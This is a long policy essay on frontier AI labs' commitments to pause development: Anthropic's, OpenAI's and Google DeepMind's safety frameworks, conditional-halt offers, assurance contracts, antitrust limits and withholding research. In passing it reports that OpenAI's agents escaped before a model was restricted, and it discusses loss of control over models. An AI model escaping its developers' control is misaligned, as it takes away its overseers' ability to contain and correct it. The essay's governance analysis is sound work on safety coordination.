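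Google DeepMind also became more explicit about competitors. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said it would pause further development or release, or take other precautions such as more precise testing, if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In 2026, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

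### A lab with a two-month lead

Suppose a lab can't show that its next model is safe, and the model is capable enough to trigger the strictest rules of whichever policy the lab follows. The lab needs six months of safety work, but its closest competitor will have an equally capable model in two months, without comparable safeguards.

| Policy | Before the rival catches up | After the rival catches up |
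|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The lab must halt | It must stay halted, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | It must halt if it can't otherwise make the risk acceptable, unless the rival is already "about to pass" the threshold | It may lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and presses for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It must delay only if two months is a significant lead and the rival won't have such a model "soon" | It may continue, but must explain why in a risk report |
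| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | No duty to halt | No duty to halt |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | It must halt development of a Critical model | It may relax its safeguards once the rival releases its model, but must stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind framework, February 2025 | It must not release the model until managers approve the case for its safety | It may depart from the framework because others haven't adopted similar measures |

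Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the lab would finish its six months of work, and the rival would lead for the last four. Under the 2024 exception, the halt might last two months, or less if the lab decided its rival was about to catch up.

Version 3.4 is harder to apply because Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant". A model that a rival will finish in two months is arguably coming soon, in which case the lab has no duty to delay. On a more demanding reading, the lab must delay until its lead is no longer significant. If that meant a lead of less than one month, the lab would halt for about a month and could then continue with five months of safety work unfinished.

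Google DeepMind's framework gives the lab more discretion about training than about release, so the lab could keep developing a model it wasn't ready to release. The rules for internal use matter because a model good enough to automate research can speed up development even if it is never released.

The Charter does not restrain the leading lab, but it could matter if OpenAI were in second place. If OpenAI judged that the leader was careful and close to success, it would have to stop competing and offer help. The leader could then finish its six months of work and stay ahead, provided no third lab was close. None of the other policies gives the leader that much time without risking its lead.

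### The case for dropping the duty to pause

The main defender of the 2026 change is Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is well informed but not neutral.

Karnofsky argues that promises work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make it hard for people to get help with chemical or biological weapons from its models. Researchers built filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Many departments had to work together to run the filters, deal with blocked customers and limit exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without the policy, though he is unsure whether this was the best use of so much effort.

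The next levels demanded protection against government hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might need it within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. In its explanation of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that found the highest level of security "currently not possible".

If staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, the company would have to achieve a goal that nobody could meet, or stop. This put the people assessing the model under pressure to find that it hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic can be more honest about danger if admitting it doesn't automatically trigger a halt.

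The evidence was often unclear as well. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. It would be hard to persuade rivals or governments to stop on evidence like that.

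Karnofsky says pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can describe those circumstances reliably enough in advance to make a binding promise. In early 2026 he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals attract money and staff. Later events give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic paused some of its training in August and still raised $81 billion in November, although a longer halt might have worried investors more.

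The argument about distorted assessments is good evidence of a flaw in the old policy, but it doesn't show that dropping the duty was the only remedy. Outside experts, rather than employees, could have decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and the company had to stop. Anthropic replies that no established organisations do this kind of review. Under version 3.0, it promised outside review of its risk reports only when a model was highly capable and the published report left out important information. In April it also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review.

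Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, partly because they already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the new risk reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

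### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many critics who accept that the old promise was unworkable still say Anthropic broke it. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon the policy but should never have published it. He also thinks people should hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz, who takes a similar view, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before the promise required it to stop, but argues that it will now be harder for anyone to trust the company or to arrange joint restraint among labs.

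The critics cite public statements as well as private conversations. In 2023, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka says such replies were routine. He says employees also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from government hackers.

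Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing the policy's conditions for a pause, and never said that Anthropic wouldn't change them. He also says he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming law. His account is consistent with the policy, which allowed for revision. But people who heard that the conditions for a pause were clear would naturally have taken this as a reason to believe that Anthropic would pause.

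The most persuasive evidence comes from Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, who supports the new policy and has little reason to exaggerate his company's faults. Thomas wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

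Thomas also recalled that staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions of the old policy, both with the pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, but some employees had known for a year that the promise might not last, while outsiders could see only the published text.

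Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that people based decisions on the promise. He thinks Anthropic used it to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas accepts that it played some role in recruitment but disputes the last charge, because Anthropic hoped voluntary policies would become law. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and who relied on it.

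On this evidence, Anthropic broke a promise that many people had good reason to believe, though by October 2024 the written promise was weaker than the one its staff described. The footnote about competitors let the company lower its safeguards, and anyone who read it could have known that a careless rival might end the duty to pause. Karnofsky regrets that the original policy gave a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

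### What a promise can do if it lapses

A promise to halt that ends when rivals catch up can still produce most of the delay that one lab could achieve by halting alone, because once the lab has lost its lead, staying halted no longer delays the frontier. Appendix A could therefore preserve much of the benefit if Anthropic interpreted "significant lead" generously and started the delay at once.

But a halt can also prevent an accident at the lab that halts. Anthropic's 2024 exception assumed that once a rival had a dangerous model without proper safeguards, a second one would add little risk. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist who can get help from one model may not need another. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each system that might escape is a separate danger. A policy could therefore let the company relax its protections against misuse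 when a rival had none, but not its protections against losing control of its own models.

A temporary promise can also make a company prepare. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards because it expected to need them before it could launch a model, even though no rival had made the same promise. It kept the safeguards after dropping the duty to pause. Under its new safety goals, only the embarrassment of missing them pushes the company to finish difficult work on time. Karnofsky is optimistic that this will be enough, but Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to invest less than it should without the threat of having to stop.

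If several labs adopt the same rule, the outcome depends on where they start. Two labs that begin with strict safeguards and relax them only if the other is careless can both remain strict. If they begin with weak safeguards and strengthen them only when the other does, each can wait indefinitely for the other. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival offers some protection, because two labs that both followed it could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's.

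A company that promises to stop usually decides for itself when the promise has lapsed, and can rewrite it before then. The law only partly limits this discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, commits companies to proceed with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. The code strengthens the companies' promises but still depends on the same kind of judgement, because each company sets its own standard of what is acceptable.

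The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI restricted Astra in August after early evidence that it might have reached the Critical level, so a written threshold seems to have influenced a costly decision. Nine months after dropping its duty to pause, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a training run, its longest. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The delay is probably too short to settle whether he was wrong, but it is longer than any training halt the old promise is known to have caused.

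## Offers to halt if others halt

A lab that won't promise to halt alone can still promise to halt if others do. Anthropic did so in June 2026, a little over three months after it dropped its duty to pause. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes the company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if rival frontier labs did the same and it could verify that they had.

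In a conditional halt, a lab offers to halt if other labs do too. The lab gives up almost nothing until others accept, so a lab that fears losing its place can make the offer, but so can a lab that doesn't intend to halt.

### A contract among four labs

An assurance contract is the formal version of such an offer. Each party signs a promise that binds nobody until an agreed number have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

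Suppose, with invented numbers, that four labs are considering a halt. Each lab that halts loses 10 points of business but makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 points to every lab, including itself. A lab that halts alone loses 6 points overall. If three labs halt, each of them gains 2 points (three times 4, minus 10), while the fourth gains 12. If all four halt, each gains 6. Without a contract, each lab does 6 points better by carrying on, whatever the others do, so no lab halts, even though all four would be better off if they all did.

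Now suppose the labs draw up a contract that takes effect at three signatures. The table gives the result for one lab.

| Other labs that sign | The lab signs | The lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | 12 |

A lab that signs never gets a payoff below zero, because it halts only if at least two others sign. This removes the fear of halting alone, which keeps players from cooperating in a stag hunt. But a lab that expects all three rivals to sign does better by refusing, since it then gets a safer world without halting. Signing and refusing are equally good for a lab that thinks each rival has a one-half probability of signing. If every lab signs with that probability, the contract takes effect only 5 times in 16.

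A threshold of four would remove the temptation to refuse, because one refusal would leave every lab with zero points. But it would also let a single lab that doesn't believe in the danger block a halt the other three want. Anthropic's Appendix A has a similar drawback, since one careless competitor is enough to release the company from one of its duties to delay. The labs could instead keep the threshold at three and ask the government to penalize refusal. In this example, a penalty of more than 6 points would persuade the fourth lab to join.

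The figures don't include any harm to the three signers from the lab outside the contract taking the lead. Each signer gains only 2 points, so if the outside lab's progress harmed each of them by more than that, they would be right not to sign.

### What Demis Hassabis has said

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has talked about joint restraint for longer than most of his rivals, but he has changed his mind about who would have to join. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that AI rules work only if most nations agree to them. "But it has to be international," he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025), because otherwise nations would compete.

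In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so." He had long hoped that the world's best scientists would take the final steps together, at an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange and a comment by the journalist Robert Wright, who called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon.

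Wright has a point, because Chang asked only about companies, and Hassabis made the condition far harder to meet by bringing in the whole world. Still, Hassabis does seem to mean it when he says that slower progress would be welcome. That same month, when shortages of memory chips and less open research were holding the field back, he said in an interview for Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

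Hassabis made a more practical proposal in July 2026. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would at first voluntarily submit their models for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the tests before selling a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

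Under this plan, Google DeepMind wouldn't have to wait for the whole world. A board with a majority of independent members would be in charge, so the lab would no longer judge whether the time had come. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. In September he said of Amodei's plan that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

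### The staff letter and Amodei's plan

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July, describes what an offer to halt would need. It is not itself an offer, because the employees can't commit their companies to anything. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they wanted an international effort to build them. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague.

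The letter may be cautious partly because of OpenAI's involvement. Axios reported that Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's language. Some signatories were blunter when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared rapid growth in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Amodei's September essay has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself alone only to the first:

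1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

The evaluators would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how its models behave. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. That is its main value here, because a rival that doubts Anthropic could still believe METR.

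Amodei left the second step conditional because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In November he called for a federal law built on five principles. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and slow frontier development as a whole. The plan includes the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Lifland assessed.

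Neither essay contains an offer to stop if OpenAI and Google DeepMind stop. Anthropic's June statement comes closer, but the company only "expects" that it would join a pause. It also set demanding terms for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had done so.

### OpenAI's limits and the choice of a yardstick

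On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They described further progress in AI as imperative, but wanted labs to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They proposed that the limits move as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a lab show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

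Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post *People must remain in control of the future* leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, and what would happen to a lab that didn't. The post says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the post as a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is fair as the post stands, since a lab could sign up to both of its principles today and change nothing. It would no longer be fair if the labs agreed on a first limit and let somebody else decide when to raise it.

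To set a limit, the labs need a number they can all measure. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower scores. A model has a perplexity of 8 if the probability it gives the right next word is one in eight, averaged as a geometric mean. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Labs measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

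Pachocki had made the suggestion the week before and published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5. He admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a cap on computing power, a cap on perplexity would also catch labs that learn to train better models with the same chips.

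Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. An obvious objection is that the score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab under a cap could keep making its models more capable at that stage.

Ivanov quantifies this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with published weights, progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52 per cent as fast as progress among the best models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the frontier labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. It could well take less, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort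 into everything else. Even so, nearly halving the speed of progress would gain far more time than anything a lab has yet done alone.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". This is a clearer case of reciprocity than any of the 2026 halts, because Anthropic took the same step as OpenAI within two weeks and had suffered no incident that would otherwise explain it. Each company gave its rivals some useful information, though neither slowed down.

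### The scheme for coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a joint halt, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023), predates all of these offers. It proposed that a discovery by one lab should stop similar work at all of them. Alaga and Schuett were then at GovAI, the research organisation that later analysed Anthropic's policy.

The trigger is a failed test for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons. This is the main difference from the 2023 open letter, whose signatories wanted a pause to begin at once, whatever tests of the models had found. The scheme then has five steps:

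1. Labs or outside testers evaluate frontier models.
2. A lab whose model fails stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already on sale and publishes no related research.
3. It notifies the other labs, directly or through a third party, and they do the same with their own similar models.
4. The lab secures the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
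5. Work resumes only when the labs have met agreed safety thresholds.

A lab that pauses alone after an honest test gives bad results can lose its lead. Under this scheme its closest rivals stop too, so its staff have less reason to ignore such results. One of Karnofsky's complaints about Anthropic's old promise was that it gave staff that incentive. Labs further behind, whose models were not yet similar, could still partly catch up.

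The scheme might have made a difference in 2026. In April Anthropic found that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking. If that had counted as a failed test, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have had to stop work on similar models in the spring. In fact, OpenAI restricted Astra in August, after its own agents had escaped. But someone would have had to decide whether Astra was "similar" to Mythos, and Alaga and Schuett define neither that word nor the danger threshold. They want a high threshold, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes.

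They suggest that labs prepare for pauses by lining up other uses for their chips and not promising release dates. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities, though it is easier to agree with that in general than to specify the level of danger at which one's own company would stop.

Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a lab stop. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

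| Version | Why a lab would stop | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each lab decides for itself |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other labs | High |
| Shared auditor | A contract with one auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still real |
| Legal duty | The law | Very low |

### Whether labs may lawfully agree to stop

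The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they rule a few kinds illegal without hearing any justification. A deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and an agreement among labs to stop developing and releasing models would look very much like one.

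Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead says judges might be more lenient in AI cases, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the deal. But a lab's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, even if the federal government chose not to sue.

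An assurance contract faces this problem directly. It works because the labs commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but Felstead points out that these features would also help prove that an unlawful agreement exists. A vague understanding would be legally safer but much less useful.

Pachocki's plan may avoid some of the risk, since each lab would adopt the limits individually. Felstead thinks a lab that decides for itself under public pressure faces little risk. The risk would grow if labs adopted the same limit because they had privately agreed on it.

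The government could remove most of the antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could explain when they would accept a joint halt. That would reassure labs about federal enforcement but not about private lawsuits. Congress could also require labs to stop at a given threshold, and complying with that law would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

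Competition law is therefore a good reason for a lab not to sign a private contract now, but not a good reason to avoid asking for the law to change or publishing the conditions under which the lab would stop.

### Cheats and outsiders

A joint halt also gives each member a reason to cheat. If the points in the four-lab example are monthly, a lab that secretly keeps working while the other three stop gets 12 points a month instead of 6. If the others find out and resume work, all four drop back to zero. In a halt planned to last six months, cheating therefore pays only if the lab can hide it for more than three. Checks can deter a lab that reasons this way without being perfect or immediate, as long as they catch cheating within the first half of the halt. In a six-week halt, they would have to catch a secret training run within three weeks.

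Embedded evaluators could verify a halt, but only at labs that admitted them. They would see a lab's work as it happened and could confirm to rivals that a training run had stopped without revealing how the lab trains its models.

Chinese labs are the hardest outside labs to bring into a pause. Alaga and Schuett expect a lab that ignores a pause to face public pressure once people know that others have stopped. That may be true of a company that depends on American customers and staff, but a lab in Beijing has much less to fear from American opinion. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that persuading companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

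In July Altman proposed putting pressure on outsiders through an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Critics fear that start-ups would struggle to get certified, while the largest labs would manage easily with their lawyers and security teams. The plan would also put little pressure on developers that give their weights away, as several Chinese labs do, because anyone can download their models whether or not the developers have access to a market. Hassabis warned in July that open models could have grave biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

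But American labs don't need China's agreement for a short halt. Their contract could include an expiry clause letting every member resume once an outside lab comes within, say, three months of the frontier. If they had a six-month lead and their Chinese rival kept its present speed, they could stop for three months and still be ahead. Hassabis's remark that a pause by the West would be "no use" is too strong for a halt this short, though it is a reasonable objection to one that lasts for years.

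### Whether the offers are cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab with no wish to stop gains 1 point of good publicity by offering to halt if everyone else does, and would lose 10 points if it had to keep its word. If the chance that everyone accepts is 1 per cent, its expected loss is only 0.1 points, so it will make the offer. A sincere lab will make it too, and nobody can tell them apart. If the chance were 20 per cent, the expected loss would be 2 points and the insincere lab would stay silent. People can therefore learn more about a lab from its offer when others could realistically accept it.

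| Statement | What must happen first | What the lab would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every other big lab agrees, and in his view the whole world | Support a pause |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Others at or near the frontier verifiably stop | "Expects" to slow down or pause |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Nothing | Admit embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Labs agree on limits that nobody has yet set | Pass each limit only with sufficient safeguards |

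By this standard the evaluators are the only firm commitment in the table, and Hassabis's answer in Davos is the nearest to cheap talk.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that they would like the field to slow down if others slowed down too, and Musk backed Amodei's call in September. If each of them cared only about American rivals and meant what he said, a contract that takes effect once three labs sign would already have enough signatures. Since no such contract exists, some of them must be waiting for China, for a change in the law or for a way to check on the others, or else they don't want to stop. A lab's response to those obstacles is better evidence of its intentions than its offer. Anthropic has let evaluators in and asked Congress for binding rules, and OpenAI has published scores that help its competitors. On the other side, Bores complains that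 OpenAI has fought mandatory audits, and Axios quotes him on the "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while they pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

A conditional offer can still be useful when rivals are likely to refuse. One proposal, from an online discussion of what a careful lab should do if others won't pause, is for the lab to draft the full agreement it wants, including rules for monitoring, enforcement and lobbying. The agreement would bind no one until enough competitors had signed, so the lab could propose strict terms. The lab would then send the draft to its rivals, invite changes, record their answers and publish any refusal. A company that had turned down a specific text could no longer say that nobody asked, and its staff, customers and regulators could ask why it refused.

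Governments could also use the text. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight with an export-control order, and the two sides spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without established rules. After the next serious incident, officials may again want to act within days. A draft that several labs had accepted would give them a threshold, a testing procedure and conditions for resuming work. Once they made it law, the competition problem would largely disappear.

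None of this happens if the offer stays as vague as those made so far. A promise to stop if the whole world stops has no specific terms that rivals could refuse or officials could enforce. It also lets a lab say it is willing to halt while it trains its next model, and tell worried employees that other labs are at fault, even when those labs have made the same promise.

A lab can make its offer harder to dismiss by starting to halt before others agree to. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to extend its delay. It could announce that it will wait six weeks in any case, and another six if OpenAI and Google DeepMind each postpone a comparable run and let evaluators confirm it. Its lawyers would have to present this as the company's own policy, so that a rival's matching delay didn't look like accepting a deal. Within weeks the other labs would have to join or be seen to decline, and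 Anthropic would have risked only the first six weeks.

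## Withholding research from publication

Unlike delaying a training run, withholding research slows a lab's rivals more than the lab itself. Self-interest and caution can therefore both lead a lab to withhold research, and it needs no promise from anyone else before it acts. But it cannot stop another lab from making the same discovery and publishing it for every developer to use.

Withholding a discovery slows only the labs that haven't yet made it themselves. Suppose lab A discovers a training method in January, and labs B and C would discover it independently in July and November. If A publishes at once, all three have the method in January. If A withholds it and B publishes, C gets it in July. If B withholds it too, C has to wait until November.

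If a lab leads the field, withholding a method does little to delay the frontier, except that the lab can't borrow the improvements others would have made to it. But withholding also lengthens the lab's lead, so halting its own work later could delay the frontier by more. Secrecy can also hinder mutual restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### One publisher among many

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but each judges the step separately and may be wrong. If the step is harmful, a single member who mistakenly thinks it useful can cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

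If each of N labs has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful result safe to publish, and their errors are independent, the probability that the result is published is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For five labs with a 10 per cent error rate, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The table shows how the figure falls as more labs decide never to publish results of this kind.

| Labs that might still publish | Chance that the result gets out |
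|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% |
| None | 0% |

The first lab to stop publishing lowers the risk by about seven percentage points, and the last lowers it by ten. Withholding results therefore does more good when other labs withhold them too, but a lab that stops alone still does some good. But the gain is modest because labs make many discoveries. If the five labs faced ten such results, they would publish about four on average, and the chance of keeping all ten secret would be about one in 200.

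The labs' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because their staff read the same arguments and often used to work together. If all five always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 10 per cent, as with one lab. On the other hand, any of thousands of employees could reveal a result that their lab had decided to withhold.

The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner often pays too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less. A lab about to publish a discovery should likewise consider that others may have already made it and kept quiet.

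Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each member of a group become more reluctant to act alone, until the group as a whole acts about as often as it should. To bring the risk that at least one of five labs makes an error back down to 10 per cent, each lab would have to cut its error rate to about 2 per cent. The labs could also compare their reasoning before anyone publishes, but this is difficult because a lab may have to reveal its discovery in order to discuss whether to publish it.

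One of the paper's historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite make policy without proper public scrutiny. They knew the article might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the benefit outweighed that risk.

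Whether they were right depends on the value of what they published, which the model takes as given. If a disclosure is useful, having many possible publishers helps, because one of them will probably go ahead even if the others are too cautious. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone more generally and notes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else.

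The unilateralist's curse can also apply to withholding research. Bostrom and colleagues extend it to cases in which any one party can block a useful step, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. One lab's silence rarely blocks a training method for good, because several labs may discover the same method. But only the lab that built an unreleased model can study it. If that lab wrongly decides that a finding about the model's behaviour is too dangerous to share, perhaps nobody else can supply it.

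### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers benefit only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders benefit if the publication alerts them to a danger they had missed, and if they can find a remedy and spread it at a reasonable cost.

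Software flaws usually do well on this test because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Researchers therefore tend to warn the company first and publish soon afterwards. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to replace the whole system, which most owners would be slow to do.

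Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often more like the locks. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and nobody can issue a patch for that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication would harm security more than it helped. They wrote before AI models could find software flaws in large numbers. Defenders can repair many of those flaws quickly, so the balance may have shifted towards disclosure for that kind of danger.

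They reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Parfit's reasoning supports them. If every lab used the excuse, each would publish because the others were about to.

Their main concern is deliberate misuse, but they suggest that the same reasoning applies to careless use. If a frontier lab published its training methods, the careless user would be a rival developer with poor safeguards, and the defence would be alignment research. Nobody yet has a reliable remedy for a highly capable model that escapes control, which is a strong reason not to help such a rival build one.

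The decision depends on what the lab has to publish.

| Material | Who gains most from it | Reason to withhold it | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability methods, such as a better way to train models | Developers skilled enough to use the idea but not to discover it | Rivals progress faster | Outsiders learn what labs are doing and how fast the field is moving |
| Safety findings, such as a way to detect deception | Every lab with the same problem | Some also make models more capable | Rivals can't adopt a safeguard they don't know about |
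| Dangerous findings, such as a flaw in encryption | Attackers if the repair is slow, defenders if it is quick | Attackers may act first | Defenders need to know what to repair |
| Model weights | People who can't afford to train the model | The lab can't recall them | Outsiders can study the model directly |

Some research helps both safety and capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is useful for safety, but it also makes the model a better product. Some safety researchers say they should share almost all AI research only with trusted colleagues. Far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment, so any general insight is likely to help capabilities more.

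Other researchers answer that few ideas greatly advance capabilities, and that labs ignore most of the ideas they read about. Labs have plenty of ideas but don't know which ones work. This is a good defence of publishing an outsider's speculative essay but a poor one for a frontier lab's paper, because a lab that reports that a method improved its best model shows rivals that the method works.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

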